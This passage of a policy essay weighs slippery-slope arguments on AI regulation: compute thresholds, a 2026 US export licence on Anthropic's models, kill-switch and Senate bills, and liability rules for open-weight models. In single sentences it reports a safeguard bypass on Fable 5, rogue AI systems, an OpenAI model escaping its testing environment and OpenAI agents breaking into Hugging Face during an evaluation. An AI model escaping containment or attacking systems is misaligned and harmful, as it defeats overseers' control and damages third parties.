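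A federal override could also lead to the stricter regulation its supporters want to avoid. Congress is unlikely to override state safety laws without replacing them, and a national standard would need its own definition of a covered model. SB 53 already provides for this by requiring the Department of Technology, when it recommends new definitions, to follow a federal one where that fits the law's purpose. A federal threshold would be harder to escape than a state one, and a later Congress could require licenses for models above it in a single vote. People who fear the slope therefore have as much reason to read the text of a federal override carefully as they had with SB 1047.

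From 2024 to March 2026, states mostly moved towards lighter duties and less official discretion, in each case because a governor or the bill's opponents had enough power to insist. During 2026, pressure shifted towards stricter rules. Besides the New York bill on minimum standards, Anthropic began proposing a threshold of 10^25 in June, and Newsom recommended compulsory outside testing and an emergency shutdown power in November. None of these had become law by early December.

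Newsom's change is the most informative because the slope test concerns people like him, who refused a strong law and later wanted much of what was in it. If a year of reports under SB 53 had persuaded him, that would be a slope in which people learn from the first step. But the alarm over AI systems that had gone rogue is a simpler explanation, and it would have existed without SB 53. The same difficulty is greater for the federal licence order of 2026, because the administration that issued it had spent its first year removing thresholds.

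## The 2026 federal licence order as a test case

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement lasted eighteen days. No other American action has come as close to the licensing feared in the first slope claim. The administration that imposed it had already revoked Biden's reporting threshold and abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. Opponents of thresholds can point out that licensing arrived, but defenders can reply that no federal threshold remained to cause it.

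### The order of June 2

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Only selected partners could use it, for defensive work. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes what followed. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, floated the idea of licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, and the technology industry and other parts of the White House pushed back. President Trump was due to sign a milder order on May 21 but pulled out at the last minute. The version he signed on June 2 gave the government 30 days with a model before release, down from 90 in a leaked draft.

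Executive Order 14409, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary review:

1. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber capability to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model."
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building reaches that level.
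3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners," whom the developer and the government choose together.

The threshold is based on a model's measured ability rather than its training compute, so an efficient model can't fall below it by using less compute, as it could with a threshold of 10^26 operations. However, developers can't look the threshold up. Agencies had until August 1 to work out the details. Under a final clause, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models.

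CSIS called the order light-touch and doubted that it would change much in practice, since the main developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Latham & Watkins, also called it light-touch in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*.

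Other readers were warier. Kristian Stout's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), published by the International Center for Law & Economics on the day of the signing, praises the decision to keep review voluntary but warns that review could still become "a de facto gatekeeping regime." The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) similarly warns that the review periods and the tier of trusted partners "could harden into de facto compliance expectations."

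Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points to a gap in the order that most press reports missed. The 30 days run until a model's release to trusted partners, not its public release. The order doesn't limit how long the model may then stay with those partners, so a developer and the White House could agree to keep it there indefinitely.

### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government heard about it.

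The severity of the bypass remains in dispute. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) relays David Sacks's account of the government's side. According to Sacks, the bypass could have helped someone operate a cyber weapon, and Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

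Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only routine capabilities. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model tested, including small and older ones, could reproduce the most worrying result. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but it named the models, so others could check it.

The company also had reason to suspect that a grudge was behind the order. The Defense Department had been trying since February to label it a "supply chain risk," and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities.

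The order restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that applying the same standard to its competitors would halt nearly all new releases.

On June 26 the department exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless requests more often. The company promised the government early access to, and to the safeguards on, future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. The department reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances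 changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5," as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The June 2 order, however, gave no official the power to approve a model.

### GPT-5.6 and the habit of waiting

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it released them to a small group of partners instead. According to a column by the law firm Steptoe, about 20 organisations approved by the White House got access to the flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. The list was not public, and nobody could apply to join it.

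No licence requirement is known to have applied to GPT-5.6. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but two weeks earlier it had seen Anthropic lose its newest products overnight. On July 8 the administration cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) treats this sequence as government approval in all but name. That is a fair description, so the rollout counts as de facto licensing.

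The technology writer Timothy Lee (2026) observed that the rollout also weakened the theory that the administration was only punishing Anthropic. OpenAI had much better relations with the White House but still had to wait twelve days. The company said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

### Why lawyers called the letter novel

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. The department usually does this by publishing a rule that covers a type of product. But it can also send a private letter telling a single company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction, and the requirement applies at once. Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. The department has used such letters fairly often to stop American firms from selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular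 Chinese customers.

The letter to Anthropic cited two grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

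The firm and other lawyers saw three departures from past practice:

- **The item.** The Diffusion Rule would have controlled model weights. This letter apparently controlled the model itself.
- **The export.** People who used Fable 5 sent it a question over the internet and got an answer back, and never received the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the position that using software remotely in this way is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the department already had that power.
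- **The reach.** The regulation on military intelligence concerns named countries. The letter covered every foreign national in the world, Canadians included.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) adds that the method was familiar and the breadth unprecedented.

Rozenshtein still found the legal framework plausible on its face. Export rules define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and a model's answer might qualify if it helped someone carry out a cyberattack. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the letter controlled the models and did not mention particular answers. It also rejects the argument that, because a rival could train a copy on a model's answers, access is as good as an export. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from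 a finished program, yet the export rules don't treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the directive, arguing among other things that it went beyond the Export Control Reform Act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). A week later the department withdrew the requirement. A company that gets its product back within three weeks has little reason to sue, and a customer may struggle to continue a case once the order is withdrawn, so the department may be able to use such letters again before a judge rules on them.

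The legal theory also reaches well beyond the two models. Mayer Brown warns that if remote use counts as an export, the department could treat other AI products sold over the internet the same way, especially security tools that look for flaws in software. This is the closest American example of government licensing of software in the broad sense. It rests on a reading of export law, not on a compute threshold or any other AI safety rule.

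### Did compute thresholds lead to the licence?

The slope test starts with identifying the exact step that is feared. The June order imposed a narrow kind of licensing that covered two models and legally restricted only their use by foreigners, though for a short time its effect was very wide. An opponent who counts the order as the arrival of licensing can't also attribute to it the harm that a permanent regime for all software would cause.

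If earlier reporting rules led to the order, they most likely did so by making it easier to issue, but the letter reused almost nothing from them. It named two products, so it did not need to define a powerful model, and its authority came from a 2018 law. California's threshold of 10^26 operations had been in force since January, but the department did not cite it as a reason for the order.

Removing federal rules may even have made the letter cruder. The Diffusion Rule would have created an export category for model weights, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes, but without it the department had no ready category for an AI model. It reached for a private letter and a regulation about military intelligence. (The old category would have covered weights and not remote use, so it might not have given the department what it wanted.)

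Anthropic's testing arrangements with the government, which began nearly two years earlier under Biden, did survive. CAISI's researchers tested both the old safeguards and the new ones before the department lifted the licence requirement. In this case, earlier oversight seems to have made the requirement easier to end. Without people who could test the new filter, officials would have had to rely on the company's claims about it or keep the models off the market.

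The people who changed their minds were inside the administration, and they did so after Anthropic announced Mythos. When Hassett discussed an approval process like the one for drugs in the spring, the only federal compute threshold had been gone for more than a year. Nobody has suggested that reports filed under that threshold persuaded him.

The episode is therefore mainly evidence about the fourth question, how likely the feared step is without the first step. Suppose one person had put the chance of licensing appearing during a presidential term with no federal threshold at 5%, and another had put it at 30%. What happened is six times as likely on the second view, so someone who had found the two equally credible should now favour the second by six to one.

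The comparison is still incomplete, because no one has seen how an administration with a reporting threshold would have reacted to Mythos. It might have imposed a licence sooner, because it would already have had an office to run one, or it might have known enough about Anthropic's models to treat the Amazon report as minor.

### Did voluntary review become compulsory?

The other reading starts from the order of June 2 rather than from compute. Dean Ball had argued against compute thresholds in 2024 and later served in the Trump administration. On June 26, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that he had called the order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" when Trump signed it. He added, "This analysis has proven correct," and cited the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6. He also complained that nobody, including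 the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

The timing supports Ball, since a compulsory licence came ten days after a promise that review would be voluntary. But his claim was about what the order already was, so it is closer to Vance's Trojan horse than to a slippery slope. To make it a slippery-slope argument, one would have to show that the order made the letter or the GPT-5.6 restrictions more likely.

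It is hard to show that the order led to the letter. Mayer Brown lists two grounds for the letter, both from export law rather than the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the suspension of Anthropic's model as one of the administration's "other approaches," separate from the order. The order had also not yet produced anything the department could use. On June 12 the classified tests were still in preparation, and the deadline for the review framework was seven weeks away. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) is right that the order would prepare the way for a mandatory regime by creating a government test that can show when a model has become dangerous, but the letter went out before that test was ready.

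Anthropic had already worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so the letter was not a way to force review on an unwilling company.

Ball's own explanations for the letter suggest that the order didn't cause it. According to Steptoe's column, Ball could not tell whether the letter was an attack on Anthropic in particular or came from extreme hawkishness about national security. Either motive would have been enough without the order. The simplest explanation is that Mythos caused both documents. It alarmed officials in April, and some of them produced a mild order. When the Amazon report arrived, others used a stronger tool that had been available since 2018.

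The order may still have changed attitudes by making it seem normal for the federal government to have a say in releases, but ten days is very little time for that to happen, and the officials concerned had been arguing about Mythos for two months.

GPT-5.6 is better evidence for Ball. OpenAI explained that it was limiting the release while it worked with the administration on the order's framework and on "a repeatable process for future model releases." The rollout also followed the order's design, with a preview for the government, then a set of partners known to officials, then everyone else. (Anthropic had been releasing Mythos to selected partners since April, so the order did not invent the pattern.)

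The order and the letter look like two decisions that combined badly. The order created a voluntary procedure, and the letter showed what might happen to a company that displeased the government. Neither amounts to a licensing regime for the industry, but a developer who knows about both will ask permission. The Center for American Progress makes the same argument about the administration's steps as a whole. This explanation fits the evidence better than any in which the order led to the letter.

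If so, the analysts who called the order light-touch were right that it gave officials no power to stop a release, but they predicted its effects badly. CSIS also doubted that developers would deal with the government any differently, yet within four weeks OpenAI was holding back a finished model. Stout and the lawyers at Ropes & Gray, who had described de facto control as a risk, predicted June's events better, although what made the scheme compulsory came from outside it.

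### The clause that denied licensing

The last question in the slope test is what could stop the slide. One suggestion was a clause forbidding officials to require approval before release. The order seems to contain such a clause, but the clause failed within ten days, for reasons visible in its wording.

The clause states that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing. It doesn't forbid licensing under some other authority, and a later section preserves departments' existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department could issue its letter without contradicting the order. The clause also conceded little, because, as Just Security's essay on the chokepoint state points out, the President could not lawfully have created a mandatory regime without some basis in statute, and the order cited none.

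An effective clause would have to bar officials from requiring approval before release under this law or any other. Only Congress could make that ban last, since a president can revoke an executive order at any time. But after June, many members of Congress were more interested in specifying in law when the government may block a model.

Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* draws a different lesson, that officials improvise when legislators fail to pass real rules. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the White House's informal request, but doing so threatened to worsen an already poor relationship. On this view, refusing a modest rule leads to arbitrary control, which reverses the slippery-slope argument. The June episode fits this view well, but a statute would not necessarily have restrained this administration, which was willing to stretch export law and might have stretched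 an AI law too.

### From August to December

In early August the administration reportedly finished the review framework that the order had called for and declined to publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), a Center for American Progress article, said in mid-October that the framework was still secret, and that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had been allowed to read it. They therefore can't tell how it treats open-weight models or whether it is stricter than the order. They also couldn't tell if it became stricter later, so secrecy makes it easier for the small, unnoticed changes that Volokh describes to occur.

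Congress meanwhile considered several ways of giving the government an explicit power to stop a model.

The first was the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. It would require large developers to be able to throttle or shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The penalty for disobeying could be $20 million a day.

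Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) discussed the bill alongside two recent events, the June export controls and an OpenAI model's escape from its testing environment the week before. The escape probably did not prompt the drafting, because the bill's text is stamped July 13, ten days before its introduction.

This bill is more interesting than the letter for the first slope claim because it uses compute. It covers systems whose training computation would cost more than $100 million, the same figure as in SB 1047. It applies to companies with at least $500 million in revenue from such systems and requires incident reports within 15 days, and both numbers match California's SB 53. If the drafters took these figures from the state laws, that is the kind of evidence we should expect if earlier laws made later regulation easier, though copying three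 numbers saves a drafter very little work. The secretary would also have to update the definitions by rule every year, with no minimum for the cost figure. a16z objected to this power in SB 1047, and California's legislators took it out of SB 53.

In September the Senate took up a broader draft. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that negotiators wanted developers to have a "duty of care" to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. They also wanted the government to be able to block certain releases, with federal courts involved. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported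 that the draft would also override state AI laws. It would therefore combine the federal override that the White House wanted with a power that the President's order had disclaimed.

Anthropic circulated its own draft in October, with a much higher bar for blocking a model (The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026)). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in June, days before the letter, that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. In November he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor.

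| Proposal | What lets the government act | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | An incident that has already happened, such as ten deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control | Secretary of Homeland Security, with court review afterwards |
| Senate draft (September) | A release that the government considers unsafe | The government, with a role for federal courts |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | An imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people | A federal judge in Washington |
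| Amodei's proposals (November) | Training that the government considers risky | The government |

None of these proposals had become law by early December. All of them let a developer proceed unless the government acts, so none is a licensing law in the sense used here. The Senate and Anthropic drafts would also involve a court. All the proposals are milder in form than what OpenAI accepted in June without any law.

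The evidence that the June letter began a slippery slope to these proposals is mixed. Rozenshtein, the Center for American Progress and Anthropic all argued that improvised control should give way to a process with published standards, which is how administrative burden would be expected to work. But Anthropic and Amodei already wanted a power to block models before the letter arrived, so the letter did not persuade them of the need for one. The alarm just before the senators' talks became public also had other sources. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) mentions an Anthropic researcher who had resigned with a warning that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade, and company leaders who had called for slower development.

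## What became of liability rules and open models

The claim that liability leads to bans on open models has been tested less than the claim about licensing, because most of the liability rules that opponents feared never took effect. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the European Commission abandoned its AI Liability Directive. The EU did pass a revised Product Liability Directive, but it applies only from December 9, 2026. Officials in Washington still spent much of 2026 discussing how to keep American companies away from Chinese open models, so the question is whether liability contributed to those discussions.

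### Liability under SB 1047

SB 1047 required developers to guard against "critical harm." The June 2024 version, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, defined this as mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or comparably grave harm. An attack that shut down one hospital would probably not have qualified. Either way, the hospital couldn't have sued under the bill, because only the attorney general could enforce it.

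The attorney general could ask a court for damages on behalf of the people harmed and for an order to delete the model and its weights. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a $100 million model the first fine would be at most $10 million, so a developer thinking of publishing weights had much more reason to worry about damages. A deletion order would mostly hurt closed developers, because copies of a published model would remain on other people's machines.

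Legislators softened the enforcement provisions that summer. They dropped the threat of perjury charges and left only the state's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. According to the committee's summary, the June version required harm or an imminent threat for damages and court orders, but not for the fine. The final bill applied that requirement to all the attorney general's lawsuits, a change that Anthropic had requested, according to Brookings.

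This last change would have helped open-weight developers less than closed ones. Both would have been safe from a lawsuit while nothing went wrong, but once a threat became imminent, only a closed developer could still have repaired the model or switched it off.

Brookings thinks the switch to "reasonable care" probably reduced safety but gave developers more legal certainty, because courts have applied that standard for hundreds of years. But courts have never applied it to published model weights, so developers would have waited some years for that certainty.

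### Altered copies and the shutdown duty

The August 2024 Reason article *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation* argued that the bill demanded "superhuman foresight" of developers, who would have to predict how strangers might alter their models. The original developer remained responsible for derivatives, including copies with the safeguards removed and copies combined with other software.

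Responsibility for a copy of a model passed to whoever fine-tuned it beyond the limit set in the bill. The May 16 version had no such limit, so one company could keep altering another's model indefinitely without taking over the liability.

The final bill would have left open-weight developers responsible for the misuse they most needed protection from. A criminal could strip out a model's safeguards for a few dollars, far below the $10 million in retraining costs above which responsibility would have shifted from the original developer. A company that spent more than that would be easy to find and sue. Supporters could answer that such cheap misuse is also the easiest to foresee. Lowering the limit would have shifted responsibility from the original developers to the small teams that Andrew Ng was worried about.

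The final text met part of Reason's objection by narrowing the kinds of harm that counted. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could readily find elsewhere, and harm done by the model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to the danger.

The final version of the shutdown duty did not prevent open release, because a company that published a model's weights only had to be able to shut down the copies it controlled. The remaining risk was that a jury would find publication careless.

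### Three European laws

The EU AI Act regulates developers directly and does not give victims a right to damages. It treats open models separately, and a developer who breaks its rules for general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no exemption for open source. The final Act excuses developers who release a general-purpose model's weights under a free licence from keeping technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. These developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it limits the model to research or restricts companies with many users. Meta's Llama licence seems not to qualify, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly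 users to ask for separate permission.

Developers lose the exemption if their model carries systemic risk, which the Act presumes above its higher compute threshold. They must then meet the Act's heavier duties, including reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft, whether or not they publish the weights. The Act also lets the Commission ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, which is the closest thing in European law to the rollback requirement in the podcast's version of the second chain. A developer that has published its weights can take the files off its own website but can't recall the copies, so it could comply only if the Commission accepted removal from the website as enough.

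The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have made it easier for victims of AI systems to win negligence cases. Victims often can't see inside these systems, so a court could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk ones. In some cases it could also have presumed that a developer's carelessness had caused what the system did, unless the developer proved otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

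The revised Product Liability Directive is stricter. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects even if they took every care. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. The hospital in the earlier example couldn't sue under this directive either, but a patient injured during the attack might be able to.

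The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a car maker builds such software into a car and it fails, the car maker is liable, not the volunteers who wrote it. LAION, the non-profit that warned the Parliament in 2023, should be fairly safe under this rule. Meta or Alibaba may not be, because under the directive, supplying a product free of charge can still be commercial. Courts may also have to decide whether a file of weights is software at all, since the preamble says that information, including mere source code, is not a product.

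If European liability drifts toward a practical ban, the meaning of "commercial activity" is a likely starting point. With each new ruling, courts could treat a slightly less commercial release as commercial, without any legislature having to vote on the change. Rizzo and Whitman describe this kind of gradual movement.

### How liability could end open release

Whether developers would stop publishing weights, as Zoe Lofgren predicted in 2024, depends on the details of the liability rule.

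Suppose a developer would earn $20 million from a model, whether it published the weights or sold access. In the first year there is a 2% chance that criminals use the model for an attack that does $500 million of damage. If the model is closed, the developer notices the misuse, repairs the weakness and cuts the chance to 0.2% in each of the next four years. If it is open, the chance stays at 2% a year. The expected damage over five years is:

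- Closed: (2% + 4 × 0.2%) × $500 million = $14 million
- Open: 5 × 2% × $500 million = $50 million

The share of this that the developer expects to pay depends on the liability rule. (All the figures are invented.)

| Rule | Expected cost if closed | Expected cost if open | Does publishing the weights pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for every attack that used the model | $14 million | $50 million | No |
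| Strict liability, but only for the one attack in four that would have failed without the model | $3.5 million | $12.5 million | Yes |
| Negligence, with victims winning 30% of cases | $4.2 million | $15 million | Yes |
| Negligence, after juries turn against open release and its victims win 60% | $4.2 million | $30 million | No |
| Safe harbour for anyone who passes $3 million of tests before release | $3 million | $3 million | Yes |
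| The same safe harbour, but only for models the developer can withdraw, with strict liability for the rest | $3 million | $50 million | No |

A *causation requirement* makes a developer liable only for the harm its model added. SB 1047's exclusion for information available elsewhere worked this way. The requirement protects developers more as open models multiply, because an attacker who could have used any of five similar models didn't need a particular one. The first company to release an open model with a dangerous ability would face the most liability risk.

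A safe harbour can make open release viable or end it, depending on whether its standard requires developers to be able to withdraw a model. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have let private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in court. The standards those bodies wrote would have determined whether open models could qualify.

A developer that would profit from publishing its model may still profit more by selling access to it. Under the milder negligence rule, the developer in the example keeps $15.8 million by selling access and $5 million by publishing, so it will publish only if openness is worth another $10.8 million to it, perhaps because free models attract customers to its other products. It would therefore stop publishing well before the expected cost reached $20 million.

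Whether that practical ban is a mistake depends on how much downloaders would gain from the open model, which the developer doesn't count. If they would gain $100 million, strict liability prevents a release that would do much more good than harm. If they would gain only $10 million, the total benefit is $30 million against $50 million of expected damage, so strict liability correctly prevents the release, while the safe harbour allows it.

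Liability also deters only developers with something to lose. A startup with $30 million of assets can't pay a $500 million judgment, so under strict liability it expects to lose about $3 million and releases its model anyway. A foreign company with no American assets may expect to lose nothing. Strict liability would therefore drive the large American companies out of open release first and leave it to developers that victims can't collect full damages from. Lawmakers who want liability to work might then turn to a ban.

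Most of this is an objection to the first step. The slope is the rise in the share of cases victims win, from 30% to 60%, as juries come to expect more under the same statute. In this example, publishing is no longer worthwhile once victims win more than 40% of cases.

### Why developers kept models closed

New AI liability laws have not led to restrictions on open models in America or the EU, mainly because hardly any have been adopted. California adopted a small one, AB 316, which since January 2026 has barred people who develop or use AI from defending themselves in court by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it, so the law changes their legal risk very little.

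Elsewhere, liability provisions tended to be narrowed or to stall. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts safety bill that let the attorney general sue companies for non-compliance, and OpenAI then endorsed a version without that power.

Developers who held models back usually gave reasons other than AI safety regulation. In 2024 Meta withheld its Llama models that handle images from users in the EU, complaining of unpredictable regulation. This was in effect a ban in one region, and it is the best example opponents have. But Meta's main dispute was over training on Europeans' data, which privacy law governs. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited safety when he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it published as AI became more powerful.

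The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) says the leading American laboratories don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear rivals will copy them by distillation. Chinese developers have begun to tighten their terms for commercial reasons. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, describes new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The report adds that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

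In August 2025, OpenAI published its first open-weight language models in more than five years. Before releasing them, it fine-tuned them for misuse to see how dangerous they could become. Such testing is roughly what reasonable care would look like for an open model, though no AI statute required it.

Developers may still have worried about lawsuits without saying so, since a company has little reason to announce that it fears being sued over its own product. No heavy liability rule was in force, so the record can't show how developers would respond to one, only that models can stay closed without one.

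### Lawsuits under existing law

Courts had meanwhile begun to hear cases about AI without a statute specific to it. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the death of a teenage user. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as a component supplier, based on the allegation that Google had helped build its models into the product. Under this reasoning, a developer that only publishes model weights and has no part in what others build would be less likely to be held liable, though a later court could extend the reasoning.

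In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

The state can't be relying on SB 1047, which was vetoed. SB 53 doesn't make developers pay for the harm their models cause either, although it penalizes them for breaking their own published safety frameworks. So developers still have to defend their safeguards in court despite the veto, which is consistent with what Wiener had told investors about existing law.

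The suit matters to the slippery-slope argument because it makes liability for releasing open models more likely even without the safety regulation that was supposed to lead to it. If California wins, a court will have addressed which safeguards a developer owes the public, and a later plaintiff could cite the ruling against someone who published weights without any. But the defendant in this case runs its models on its own servers, and the victim is a company that distributes open models.

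### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

The strongest pressure on open models came from elsewhere. In mid-July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish the model's weights on July 27. Lawfare reported that one independent index ranked it third among all models. It was also cheaper than its American rivals.

Within days, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration had tried to restrict Chinese open models the year before. The Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have barred Americans from accessing their products without a licence. It had also drafted rules under its supply-chain powers. Security officials had considered an advisory warning companies away from the models. Officials who did not want regulation to slow innovation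 blocked all of these ideas, but some of those officials had since left, and the rise of Kimi revived the efforts.

One of the abandoned ideas was a draft executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. In terms of the calculation above, this is strict liability for a company that earns a thin margin on somebody else's model. Few hosts could have accepted those terms, so the order would have effectively banned hosting Chinese models.

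This is the closest example on record to the second slope claim, but the order is reversed. The officials started out wanting to keep Chinese models out and considered liability as a way to do it, rather than starting with a modest liability rule and moving toward a ban. Because the developers were out of reach in China, the draft made the American hosts liable, as one would expect when victims have nobody else to sue.

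Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others reacted quickly, publishing an open letter in defence of open weights on July 24, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. In the letter, which Microsoft (2026) posted, the signatories compare open models to the open-source software that American companies and federal agencies already rely on, and argue that the country's leadership will depend on a strong open ecosystem, not on a single frontier model. They also warned against "premature restrictions," according to TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'*.

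OpenAI and Google signed within days, leaving Anthropic as the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Resistance grew, whereas the political-power mechanism predicts that it would dwindle. By 2026 the defenders of open weights included the largest chip maker, the largest software company and two of the three leading closed laboratories.

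### Anthropic's position and its critics

In Anthropic's answer, published on July 27, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He also argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop terrorists or foreign armies from using them. That is a good argument against the measure under discussion in Washington, and it would apply equally to the draft order on hosting.

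Amodei supported three other measures: tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory pre-release safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought a capable model might help someone make a biological virus quickly, while developing a defence against it would take years.

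The testing proposal gives the dispute over the word "ban" practical consequences. Anthropic would use tests to determine whether open models are more dangerous. To be fair, a test has to assume that users will remove an open model's safeguards. It doesn't have to assume this for a closed model, so the same model could pass as a closed product and fail as an open one. If the government can block the release of models that fail, as Amodei had proposed in June, open release would end above some level of capability, though no law would mention open weights. He hopes that new training methods will make open models safer, which would reduce the problem.

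Masnick was therefore pointing to a real possibility when he accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good, although his headline goes further than Anthropic's text. He also argues that distillation is a form of learning, not theft, and doubts that Moonshot could have copied Claude Fable 5 so soon after its release. He worries most that restrictions would leave the world building on Chinese models, much as the internet came to run on Linux.

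The argument over distillation also includes a slippery-slope claim. Advocates of open models told Axios that if officials treat distillation as theft, they could end up restricting independently developed models. This could happen because distilled and independently developed models are difficult to tell apart. When reporters asked Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, whether recent Chinese models had copied his company's systems, he said it was too early to tell.

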